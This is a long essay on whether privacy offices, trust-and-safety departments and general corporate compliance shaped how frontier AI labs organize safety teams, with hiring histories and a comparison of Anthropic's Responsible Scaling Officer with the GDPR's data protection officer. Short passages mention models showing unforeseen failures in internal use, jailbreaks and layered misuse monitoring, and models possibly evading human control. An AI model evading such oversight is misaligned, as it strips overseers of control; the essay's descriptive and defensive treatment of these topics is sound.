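# Did privacy-era corporate compliance shape how AI labs organize their safety teams?

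## Privacy offices, trust-and-safety departments and AI safety teams

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable AI systems employ people to keep those systems from causing serious harm. Some do research on the models. Others test models before release, block abusive customers, protect trained models from theft, or check whether the company is following its published safety policy. Much of this work would be familiar to someone who worked at a large internet company in the 2010s. Those companies had privacy offices, which make sure a company handles personal data legally, and trust-and-safety departments, which write and enforce rules against abuse by users.

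Resemblance alone cannot show that privacy offices and trust-and-safety departments shaped AI safety teams; that requires historical evidence. AI labs may have inherited a structure from privacy offices, both may have taken it from an older corporate practice, or the labs may have developed it independently because they faced a similar problem. The explanation may differ between teams in the same lab.

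### Privacy offices

A privacy office protects the people whose data a company holds, chiefly from the company itself. Its staff review planned products that use personal data, answer requests from people to see or delete their records, check supplier contracts, train colleagues, and decide whom to notify after a leak. A chief privacy officer usually runs the office. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, also requires many organizations to appoint an independent data protection officer.

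Privacy offices existed before the GDPR, which made them bigger and more uniform. TeachPrivacy's *The Triumph of the Privacy Profession* describes an occupation that began with a handful of chief privacy officers whose job nobody else understood. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders, and complained that scholars had spent years criticizing weak American statutes without looking at what companies actually did.

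In the United States, much of the pressure came from consent orders with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. These are settlements in which a company accepts binding obligations without admitting that it broke the law. In 2011 the FTC reached one with Google over Buzz, a social network launched through Gmail. The agency alleged that Google had enrolled some users in parts of Buzz even after they clicked an option to decline. The settlement was the first to require a comprehensive privacy program, with independent audits every two years for 20 years.

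Other companies received similar terms. The Westin Research Center's *What FTC Enforcement Actions Teach Us* (2014) counted at least 47 cases since 2002 in which the FTC faulted a company for lacking an adequate privacy or security program. The settlements used fairly standard wording that required little more than appointing a trained officer and assessing risks regularly. Companies had to have an office but could largely decide what it did. The FTC's (2019) order against Facebook was far more prescriptive. It required Facebook to review every new or modified product for privacy before introducing it, write down its decisions, and document any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users.

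### Trust and safety

Trust-and-safety departments, by contrast, protect users from other users, such as fraudsters, spammers, harassers and people who trade images of child abuse. *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, part of the Trust & Safety Professional Association's curriculum, credits the online marketplace eBay with early use of the term. At eBay, "trust" meant buyers' and sellers' trust in each other and in the company, and "safety" meant keeping them safe.

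TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* divides trust-and-safety work into several jobs. Policy staff draft the rules on what users may post or sell. Operations staff manage the daily queue of moderation decisions and often the outside firms that employ the moderators. Engineers build machine-learning models that detect violations at scale. Investigators trace networks of abusers, and a separate group answers requests from the police. None of this requires thinking about how the company itself handles data. A privacy officer might well object to some of it, since catching abusers means looking at what users do.

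Law played a smaller part in shaping trust-and-safety departments. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 freed platforms from most liability for what their users posted and left them free to moderate, without specifying how. By the mid-2010s, according to Citron and Waldman (2026) in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors working on moderation. Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, summarizes their account as one in which companies built their own structures step by step and learned by watching peers and competitors, under pressure from users, journalists, advertisers and politicians. *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"* (Guarna, 2026), a study of eBay between 1995 and 2007, puts more weight on business. It found that central control over users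 took hold as the start-up became a public company and had to satisfy corporate demands.

TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* notes that many trust-and-safety teams began partly to comply with early internet statutes, including the US copyright act of 1998 and the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000, and that in some companies the department grew out of the legal team. Those statutes mostly dealt with taking down particular material once a company knew of it, and unlike later privacy orders, they did not require a department or a risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act has since brought trust and safety closer to the privacy model, and Citron and Waldman think paperwork is displacing the older collaborative work. Jackson doubts that compliance is to blame for the field's decline and points to companies that no longer seem to care about the consequences. Either way, the trust-and-safety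 department that an AI lab could have copied in 2016 was more improvised than the one it could copy now.

### The teams inside an AI lab

AI safety teams have more people to protect than privacy offices or trust-and-safety departments do, and most of those people have never used the product. Their most extreme concern is catastrophic risk, meaning very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as from a mass-casualty weapon or the loss of human control over AI systems. The danger may come from a malicious customer, a thief or the model itself. Neither of the older departments had to treat its own company's product as a possible adversary.

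Alignment research deals with that last problem. It tries to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed. They paused access to the model, then used the failures to build new tests and improve its training. Privacy offices have no real equivalent to this kind of experimental science under commercial pressure. If alignment research has an ancestor, it is more likely to be the machine-learning laboratory.

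Dangerous-capability testing has a narrower purpose, which is to find out whether a model could give substantial help to someone who wants to, say, make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. At OpenAI the job has belonged to a group called preparedness. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company was looking for a head of preparedness to develop threat models (accounts of who might do harm and how), run capability evaluations and set risk thresholds. The post was in an organization called Safety Systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president in July 2026, as its head of safety left. The *Financial Times* then reported that the company had disbanded the preparedness team that month, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An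 organization chart from one year is therefore weak evidence about the next, and it is safer to compare functions than team names.

Misuse enforcement is the part of AI safety work that would be most familiar to a trust-and-safety veteran. In October 2024 Anthropic described the protections it was planning for more dangerous models. It would vet customers who needed looser safeguards and use automatic classifiers to screen requests and answers in real time. In a slower monitoring process, a cheap model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. Anthropic also planned a rapid-response process for newly discovered jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's restrictions, and human review of edge cases. The subject matter is new, but social platforms divide the work in much the same way between automatic detection, investigation and human escalation.

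Security staff protect a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from being copied and stolen. Anthropic's plans from the same month included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, planting fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeping offices for listening devices. An executive council would oversee security, using an approach aligned with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Anthropic's stated template therefore came from information security rather than data protection.

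The remaining staff administer the safety framework. A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's *Generalist, Responsible Scaling Team*, a job advertisement from the months after the policy first appeared, called the RSP a "rallying point" to which many teams' work connected. A second advertisement, *Risk Manager, Responsible Scaling Team*, describes a post that involves tracking the main risks to meeting the company's commitments, running "fire drills" to find weak spots in its procedures, and helping the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, to brief executives.

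The results can read like an internal audit. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Of all a lab's functions, this one most resembles a compliance department, so the comparison with privacy offices is most useful here and explains very little about alignment research.

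### General corporate compliance

Compliance departments are older than most privacy offices. General corporate compliance programs use officers, codes of conduct, training, hotlines and audits to prevent and detect violations of many kinds of law. In the United States, their standard form dates to 1991, when the US Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing guidelines for federal judges, introduced rules for convicted organizations.

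Jackson and Grilli, in *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, call the idea behind those rules the "carrot and stick". A convicted company faced a heavier fine if its managers had tolerated the crime and a lighter one if it had tried to prevent it. The reduction could be as much as 95 percent, according to an overview by the U.S. Sentencing Commission. To earn credit for a compliance program, a company had to meet seven criteria: have written standards, put senior staff in charge of them, take care over whom it trusted with authority, train its employees, run audits and a reporting system that employees could use without fear of retribution, discipline offenders consistently, and respond properly to any offence it found. The Commission did not start with this scheme. At its first hearing on the subject, in 1986, some witnesses mentioned antitrust compliance programs as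 something a court might impose on an offender, but nobody proposed leniency for a company that already had one.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, extended the model. It required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports and the audit committees of listed companies to set up a confidential, anonymous channel for employees' concerns about accounting. It also required the Sentencing Commission to ensure that its guidelines were strong enough to deter corporate crime. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, describe the 2004 revision, which gave compliance programs a separate guideline, defined the board's duties more precisely, extended training to senior managers and introduced periodic risk assessments.

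Courts rarely granted the discount on fines. Grilli and colleagues found that of the 4,946 organizations federal courts sentenced between 1992 and 2021, only 11 got a reduction for an effective compliance program, and nearly 90 percent had no program. These figures are little evidence of whether compliance works, because most of the offenders were small firms and a company with a good program may never reach a sentencing hearing. They do suggest that the model spread by other means. The Environmental Protection Agency adapted the criteria in 1995. A Delaware court held in 1996 that directors have a duty to ensure their company has adequate information and reporting systems, and from 1999 federal prosecutors weighed compliance programs when deciding whether to charge a company. Health and energy regulators also wrote their own versions. Grilli and colleagues quote an assessment that the sentencing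 guidelines helped create a new job, the ethics and compliance officer.

This complicates the claim that AI labs learned from privacy offices. FTC orders that required a company to appoint an officer and assess its risks imposed measures that are also part of general compliance. The link between those orders and general compliance is itself partly conjecture, because Grilli and colleagues trace the guidelines into the rules of several agencies, but the FTC is not among those they discuss. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to a process for staff to report possible noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This process resembles the accounting hotlines that listed companies have had since Sarbanes-Oxley as much as it resembles anything from a privacy office, so it isn't evidence of privacy's influence in particular.

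### How organizations come to resemble each other

Institutional isomorphism is the sociological term for the process by which organizations in the same field grow alike. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) distinguishes three forces behind it. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from others on whom an organization depends. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, since managers who do not know what works tend to copy others who seem to know. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members share a training and carry the same idea of good practice from one employer to the next. Under any of these pressures, an organization may adopt a structure because it looks legitimate, even if it does not work well.

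One way privacy compliance could influence an AI lab is through people who change jobs and bring their habits along. Keith Enright, once Google's chief privacy officer, now helps to lead the AI practice at Gibson Dunn, so he moved from privacy into AI governance, but at a law firm rather than a lab. Another way is through law, which can lead a company to produce a document that would not otherwise exist. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with Californian and European rules, and added that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond legal requirements. The effects of law are more likely to appear in the new document, since the company already had the older framework.

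The third route is templates. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, describes its commitments as in the spirit of a framework under development by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. It also mentions "emerging government policy", and it lists protecting customer privacy as separate, complementary work. Anthropic has since said it wants its policy to be an example that other companies might draw on. The fourth route is imitation of respected peers, which is how Citron and Waldman think trust and safety spread. It leaves the least evidence, because people rarely write down whom they are copying.

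Isomorphism concerns pressures that act on organizations throughout their lives, but the period in which they are founded can also shape them. In his 1965 essay *Social Structure and Organizations*, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organizations founded in the same period tend to share features, because founders build with the skills, laws and ideas available to them, and that many keep those features long afterwards. Later writers call this a founding imprint. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, when privacy reviews and content moderation were already ordinary parts of a technology company. Both labs could have absorbed these practices without ever having had a large privacy office of their own.

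### What would count as evidence

A claim that privacy or trust-and-safety work shaped part of an AI lab needs evidence of a link between them, which can be a named person who moved from that work to the lab, a document the lab drew on, or a law that applied to it. Any structure the lab is said to have copied must have existed first, and a law must have been drafted before the team it is meant to explain began work. Without evidence of a link, the claim could still be true, since much imitation goes unrecorded, but it is no stronger than the claim that the two groups reached the same solution independently.

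Comparing companies offers a further test. Google, Meta and Microsoft had large privacy offices before they built frontier AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic began as start-ups without them. If AI safety structures came from privacy offices, those at the older companies should borrow more from privacy work than those at the start-ups, at least in the start-ups' early years.

There is some support for expecting such a gap. In Bloomberg Government's *Europe's Landmark Privacy Law Gives Companies a Playbook for AI* (2025), Enright argues that the capabilities companies built for the GDPR gave them many of the tools they needed for later laws, and would do the same for the EU's AI Act. Alesya Nasimova, the head of privacy at the financial technology company Brex, says companies that have never had to comply with the GDPR would have to start from scratch. But the article is about companies such as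 Ikea and IBM preparing for a law, and privacy tools may be of no use for testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon.

The two groups also differ in more than their privacy offices, a weakness in the comparison that more examples will not fix. Google, Meta and Microsoft are older and larger than the start-ups were, and as listed companies they had Sarbanes-Oxley duties and general compliance departments. Any of these could explain a difference in how the two groups organize their safety teams. Such a difference is evidence for the influence of privacy compliance only if it involves a feature specific to privacy work, such as a form of assessment that the GDPR introduced, rather than one that any well-run compliance department would have. Similarity between the groups might mean that the privacy offices made no difference, or that the start-ups hired people who had already worked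 in them.

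## Who was hired, and from which professions

If AI labs picked up habits from older companies, they most likely did so through the people they hired. Careers are also easier to check than influence, because biographies list employers and job titles. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people who had worked in social media and online marketplaces built the teams that police misuse, and machine-learning researchers founded the alignment and capability-testing teams. Former privacy officers are hard to find in either group.

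### Moderators and policy writers

Dave Willner's career is the clearest link between a platform and a lab. He started at Facebook in 2008, helping users reset their passwords. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*, he then joined the company's original team of moderators, wrote its first systematic content policies and built the team that maintains them. In 2015 he moved to Airbnb to build its community policy team. He began working with OpenAI as a consultant after leaving Airbnb in 2021 and became its first head of trust and safety. NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* dates his appointment to February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT.

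This meets the test for a claim of descent, because Facebook's department existed first and Willner did not join a team at OpenAI that someone else had already designed. The timing also counts against privacy law as the cause. When Willner stepped down in July 2023, The Verge's *OpenAI loses its trust and safety leader* noted that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI's collection of training data only the week before. By then, OpenAI had employed a head of trust and safety for well over a year.

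Other platform workers saw Willner's team as part of their own profession. The Integrity Institute, an association of people who do this work, interviewed him and Todor Markov, an applied safety researcher at OpenAI, for the podcast episode *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?* The institute's co-founder, Sahar Massachi, concluded that both were "integrity workers" because they dealt with trade-offs and with users who try to get around the rules. Some of the work was familiar, such as stopping the image generator DALL-E from producing nudity on the day it launched. Massachi counted alignment research as integrity work too, because it also involves structure, trade-offs and incentives. Most management involves these as well, so his broader claim is evidence of how the profession defines its scope, but weak evidence of where alignment researchers learned their trade.

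Anthropic recruited from the same companies. Vinay Rao, a former head of its Safeguards department, led analytics, detection and regulatory compliance reporting at YouTube and, before that, ran teams building safety systems at Airbnb, Google and the payments company Stripe, according to Tech Policy Press' *Vinay Rao*. Colleen Mearn, who has headed enforcement and operations in the same department, managed YouTube's policies on dangerous content and medical misinformation. She then ran trust and safety operations at Clubhouse, an audio chat app, according to McCourt School of Public Policy's *Colleen Reding Mearn*.

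Two more came from TikTok. Alex Sanderford, head of trust and safety policy and enforcement, had set up TikTok's "integrity and authenticity" policy team after a decade in national security, according to Aspen Digital's *Alex Sanderford*. Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of user well-being policy, led TikTok's global mental health policy team and has a master's degree in clinical psychology, according to ASU+GSV Summit's *Ryn Linthicum*. Of these five people, two had worked at Airbnb, two at YouTube and two at TikTok. A few large platforms evidently trained much of the leadership, which is what DiMaggio and Powell's normative pressure would look like in practice.

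Anthropic uses the older name, "trust and safety", in two job advertisements. *Software Engineer, Safeguards* lists the post under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". *Trust and Safety Responsible Deployment Policy Lead* describes a job much like that of a policy manager at a social network, apart from the product. The successful candidate would oversee how policies are drafted, reviewed and approved. The advertisement warns that applicants may see sexual, violent or disturbing material and may have to respond to urgent cases on weekends and holidays.

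These hires show that the labs needed people who knew how to catch abusive users at scale, but not which procedures those people brought with them, or which they dropped because a chatbot conversation differs from a public post. Even a lab that designed its misuse team from scratch would have wanted that skill, and in 2022 nearly everyone who had it worked at platforms.

### Privacy and compliance experience

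None of these five biographies mentions a job in a privacy office. Where compliance appears, it is one duty among several. Rao's work at YouTube included reporting to regulators, and Mearn's at Clubhouse included transparency reports and a "compliance roadmap". If compliance habits reached Anthropic through its misuse team, they probably came secondhand, through people who had encountered them at platforms.

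Anthropic's security chief is a similar case. Jason Clinton became chief information security officer in 2023 after more than a decade at Google, where he had most recently led infrastructure security for the Chrome browser. Foresight Institute's *Jason Clinton* lists compliance among his responsibilities at Anthropic, along with detecting intrusions and protecting buildings, and credits him with promoting his department's work to uphold the Responsible Scaling Policy. A person responsible for compliance therefore helped carry out the safety framework, but he came from security, where he had defended software against sophisticated attackers.

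The law has since created more conventional compliance jobs. Anthropic has advertised for a content moderation specialist to manage its program for complying with online safety laws, including the EU's Digital Services Act and its British and Australian counterparts. Written assessments of regulatory risk are "the core of the work", and the specialist works with lawyers and the Safeguards department. The post would not exist in this form without those laws. But the laws concern online content, so they explain little about who tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

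This record includes no privacy officers, but it could have missed their involvement. Both labs handle large amounts of personal data and employ people to do so lawfully. Privacy lawyers seldom appear on the conference programs and fellowship pages that publish biographies of trust-and-safety leaders, and a lawyer's comments on a draft policy would leave no public trace. The careers therefore don't support the claim that safety teams inherited their structure directly from privacy offices, but they don't rule it out.

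### Specialists in weapons, extremism and espionage

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both looked for expertise that neither platforms nor AI research could supply. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic was recruiting a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and that OpenAI had a similar opening. Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* says the person Anthropic hired would design and monitor the guardrails on how its models answer questions about such weapons. OpenAI wanted researchers and a threat modeler for its preparedness team.

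By July, Anthropic was advertising for enforcement analysts, one of them for radiological and nuclear harms. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the jobs paid in the mid- to upper-$200,000s and did not involve coding. The company wanted people who had practical knowledge of fields such as biology and explosives and could think like an attacker. The title "enforcement analyst" would fit easily on a platform's organization chart, and the labs seem to have kept the platforms' division of labor here while hiring people who know about different dangers.

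The evidence for a comparable wave of extremism hiring is thinner. Kaye (2026), *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*, a Reuters story from April 2026 that is sometimes cited as evidence of one, is about a contractor. The contractor, ThroughLine, is a New Zealand start-up that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired to direct users to crisis support. When a model detects signs of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, ThroughLine matches the user with one of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. Its founder, Elliot Taylor, a former youth worker, was exploring a similar service for people drawn to violent extremism, which would probably combine a chatbot with referrals to human help.

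ThroughLine was discussing the idea with the Christchurch Call, an anti-extremism initiative formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand, but Taylor had set no release date. A counterterrorism adviser represented the initiative, so the specialists were outside the labs. Platforms have also long relied on outside firms for part of their moderation. Anthropic, however, has its own staff working on the subject. Its advertisement for a *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms* describes a post managing several teams, including one on radicalization, but doesn't state which profession that team's members came from.

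Former intelligence officers and police have mostly gone into protecting the companies themselves. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of *Financial Times* reporting, OpenAI had also hired from the CIA, and Anthropic had hired people from American intelligence agencies to watch for threats among its own employees. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. Privacy offices also deal with employees who misuse their access, but these people learned about insider threats in intelligence and police work.

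### Researchers and the people around them

Few platform veterans helped found alignment and capability testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was a biologist before joining the AI field in 2014. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before Anthropic's founding. At OpenAI, the co-founder John Schulman led alignment work before moving to Anthropic in August 2024. Another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, and the safety researcher Jan Leike led Superalignment, a team working on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe.

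The heads of OpenAI's preparedness team had similar backgrounds. In April 2025, Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, traced the team's changes in leadership. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, ran the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to AI reasoning work. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, and Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, managed daily operations. A committee led by Sandhini Agarwal, who had already spent five years at OpenAI, took over governance.

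Some of the people who worked on the safety framework came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist closely associated with the movement and a former OpenAI board member, had joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic confirmed that he was working on "trust and safety issues". That label is weak evidence of a compliance background, since Karnofsky came to the most compliance-like part of the lab from philanthropy and AI safety research.

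The professions have since become harder to separate. Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she built the "model policy" research team, which studied how a model should respond to users who show emotional dependence or early signs of mental distress. She also developed training processes for methods such as rule-based rewards, in which a model learns from how well its answers follow written rules. In January 2026 she joined Anthropic's alignment team under Leike (Field, 2026, *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*). Her subject would be familiar to a platform's policy team, but she worked on training the model to follow rules, which a platform cannot do with its users. Anthropic's *Alignment* now lists designing the model's "persona" as part of the team's work, along with investigating the model's risks. This leaves room for people with policy experience in what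 began as a research field.

### Responsible AI offices as a possible bridge

Privacy practice might have reached AI safety less directly, through the responsible AI offices that large technology firms set up from about 2018 to review AI products for unfairness and other social harms. In *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* (2021), Natasha Crampton, who led the company's Office of Responsible AI, explained that Microsoft used a hub-and-spoke model, with a central office and representatives in its product groups. She wrote that the model had already worked for privacy, security and accessibility, so by Microsoft's own account the design came partly from its privacy program.

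Google's team for initial AI assessments included privacy advisers, along with social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers. Kent Walker, the company's head of global affairs, described the team as part of a new review structure in *Google AI Principles updates, six months in* (2018). The presence of privacy advisers alone does not show that the reviews were modeled on privacy compliance.

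Interviews with people in such jobs suggest that the offices had trouble passing anything on. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) studied "ethics owners", the employees whom Silicon Valley companies made responsible for ethics. It found that they worked within the industry's existing beliefs in meritocracy, technical fixes and the market, which made it easy to turn ethics into one more corporate process. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova and colleagues, 2021) drew on interviews with 26 practitioners and found that much of the work was reactive and depended on individuals pushing for it. The interviewees wanted it built into ordinary product processes and rewarded like other work.

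*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) drew on interviews with about two dozen technology workers and found a gap between companies' stated policies and what they did. Product launches took priority, ethical aims were hard to turn into the metrics companies use to reward staff, and frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. People who raised problems took on personal risk. Samples this small cannot show how common these conditions were, and people with grievances may have been more willing to talk. The three studies also use overlapping methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears. Still, they describe offices with little power to impose a design on anyone else.

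Candela is the best candidate for a link between privacy-era corporate compliance and AI labs' safety teams. Before joining OpenAI, he led applied machine learning at Facebook and then built its Responsible AI team (Karen Hao, *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, 2021). But he joined OpenAI's preparedness team about seven months after the company had set it up and published the first version of its framework. If he brought Facebook's methods with him, they are most likely to appear in the second version, which an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete he had been closely involved in preparing. His long career in machine learning would have qualified him for the job even without his Responsible AI work.

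Outside the labs, privacy staff have taken over a good deal of AI governance. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) reported in its *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2024) that 69 percent of the chief privacy officers it surveyed had acquired responsibility for AI governance. The IAPP has an interest in its members' expanding role, and the figure leaves out companies without a chief privacy officer and mostly covers companies that buy or use AI. A bank checking a recruitment tool for bias is doing work quite close to data protection, so it makes sense to give that work to the privacy office. A lab that has to decide whether its model can evade human control has much less reason to do so.

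### How many people work on safety

The careers of a dozen leaders would be better evidence if we knew how many people they led, but estimates of safety headcount differ widely. Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column from March 2026, says the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* puts her tally at roughly 373 full-time staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. The counts ranged from two or three people at xAI to about 200 at OpenAI.

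Mentat points out that the column left "safety" undefined, which matters here because alignment researchers and trust-and-safety staff come from different professions. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* used a narrower definition, counting only full-time-equivalent technical safety researchers. It estimated 604 across the field, including universities and nonprofits, but only 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. The estimates for large labs relied partly on published research and research agendas, so they could miss engineers who spend some of their time on safety or whose work stays internal.

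The estimates of about 200 and 15 safety staff are both for OpenAI and were made within roughly a year of each other. Growth could account for some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from which jobs each estimate counted. If so, the larger figure includes many people in policy, enforcement and other jobs outside technical research, and platform veterans could make up a substantial share of a lab's safety staff without having founded any of its research teams. Neither estimate breaks the staff down by previous employer, so the size of that share is unknown.

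Both counts are also going out of date. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic said at the end of November 2026 that it planned to move more than 100 additional engineers into safety. That is equal to more than a quarter of Olson's total for all four labs. These engineers already work at Anthropic, so they will bring its habits to the job, whatever they did before. Commercial teams have been growing too. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related work rose within a year from 17 to 31 percent of open jobs at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI.

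### What a few careers can support

Former employees who describe a change in OpenAI's culture mostly blame commercial pressure. Leike wrote on leaving in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A former researcher quoted in Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by that August. Another former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who resigned in February 2026, compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's, but Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that her complaint was about advertising and the incentive it gives a company to override its own rules.

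None of the researchers who left in protest says that people from trust and safety or privacy turned research into paperwork. These researchers are not a representative sample, and those who stayed may see the same years differently. But if an influx of compliance-minded staff had been the main grievance, at least some of those who left would probably have mentioned it.

*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that AI safety is coming to resemble the trust-and-safety field. Its publisher, Foundation for Freedom Online, is an advocacy group that regards much content moderation as censorship. The piece cites "regulatory migrants" from work on disinformation, including one researcher who had been a fellow at the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. Such people exist, but they were chosen as examples because they made the move, so they cannot show how typical they are. The careers of Willner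 and Rao have the same limitation as evidence about AI safety as a whole. They are much better evidence about misuse enforcement, because the two men ran the teams responsible for it.

Hiring can also spread a practice between labs even when no one is hired from a platform company. Amodei writes that when candidates chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. He says that after a few did, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this and gives no figures. If he is right, two labs might adopt the same safety procedure because they were competing for the same researchers, and their employees' career histories would not show this.

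## Officers, committees and reporting lines

Few safety staff came from privacy offices, but a lab could have copied a privacy office's structure without hiring anyone who had worked in one. That possibility is easier to check than most because the GDPR defines the position of the data protection officer (DPO) in detail, and some details are unusual enough that a company would be unlikely to arrive at them by itself.

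### The data protection officer and the Responsible Scaling Officer

Under Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR, public bodies must appoint a data protection officer (DPO), and so must companies whose main business involves monitoring people, or handling sensitive data such as medical records, on a large scale. The company picks the officer, who needs expert knowledge of data protection law and can be an employee or an outside contractor. Managers may not tell the DPO how to do the job, or dismiss or penalize the DPO for doing it. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management and may hold another post only if it creates no conflict of interests.

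Despite this protection, the data protection officer has little power. The officer informs the company of its duties, monitors whether it meets them, advises on impact assessments when asked, and deals with the regulator. Managers can reject the officer's advice, and the company is responsible if doing so breaks the law.

Regulators have read the conflict rule strictly. In 2020 the Belgian data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its DPO also ran compliance, risk management and audit. In a 2023 case about the German company X-FAB Dresden, the EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict can exist when a DPO also decides why and how the company processes personal data, since the DPO would then be monitoring their own decisions.

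The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a commitment to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Later versions kept the post. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current in early December, gives the RSO six duties: proposing changes to the policy, approving decisions to develop or deploy models, checking major contracts against the policy, overseeing the policy's implementation and resources, handling reports of violations, and interpreting the policy in doubtful cases.

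| | DPO under the GDPR | RSO under version 3.4 of the RSP |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The company chooses someone with expert knowledge of data protection law | No rule |
| Reporting line | Directly to the highest level of management | Informs the board and the trust of decisions, together with the chief executive |
| Dismissal | The company may not dismiss or penalize the officer for doing the job | No rule |
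| Other posts | Only if they create no conflict of interests | No rule |
| Risk assessments | Advises when asked, and monitors how the company carries them out | Approves them together with the chief executive |
| Launches | No power to approve or block | Approves decisions to develop or deploy |
| Violations | Monitors compliance and deals with the regulator | Receives and handles reports from staff |
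| Changes to the rules | None; legislators make them | Proposes them together with the chief executive |

The public policy has no rules on appointment and dismissal, though Anthropic may have some in its contracts or internal documents. Those who have held the post also had the kind of second job that the GDPR discourages for data protection officers. AI Productivity, a technology site, reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer with the 2024 revision of the policy. He took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was chief technology officer. A chief science officer has a large say in decisions about what a company builds and, by the Court of Justice's reasoning, should not also monitor whether those decisions followed the rules.

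If Anthropic modeled its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) on the GDPR's data protection officer (DPO), it left out nearly everything that makes the DPO distinctive. The two roles have in common a senior person who oversees a program, secures resources for it and hears about violations. The US sentencing guidelines set out much the same criteria long before the GDPR: named individuals with day-to-day responsibility for compliance, adequate resources, and direct access to the board. The RSO can also approve a model, a power that comes from neither the DPO role nor the guidelines.

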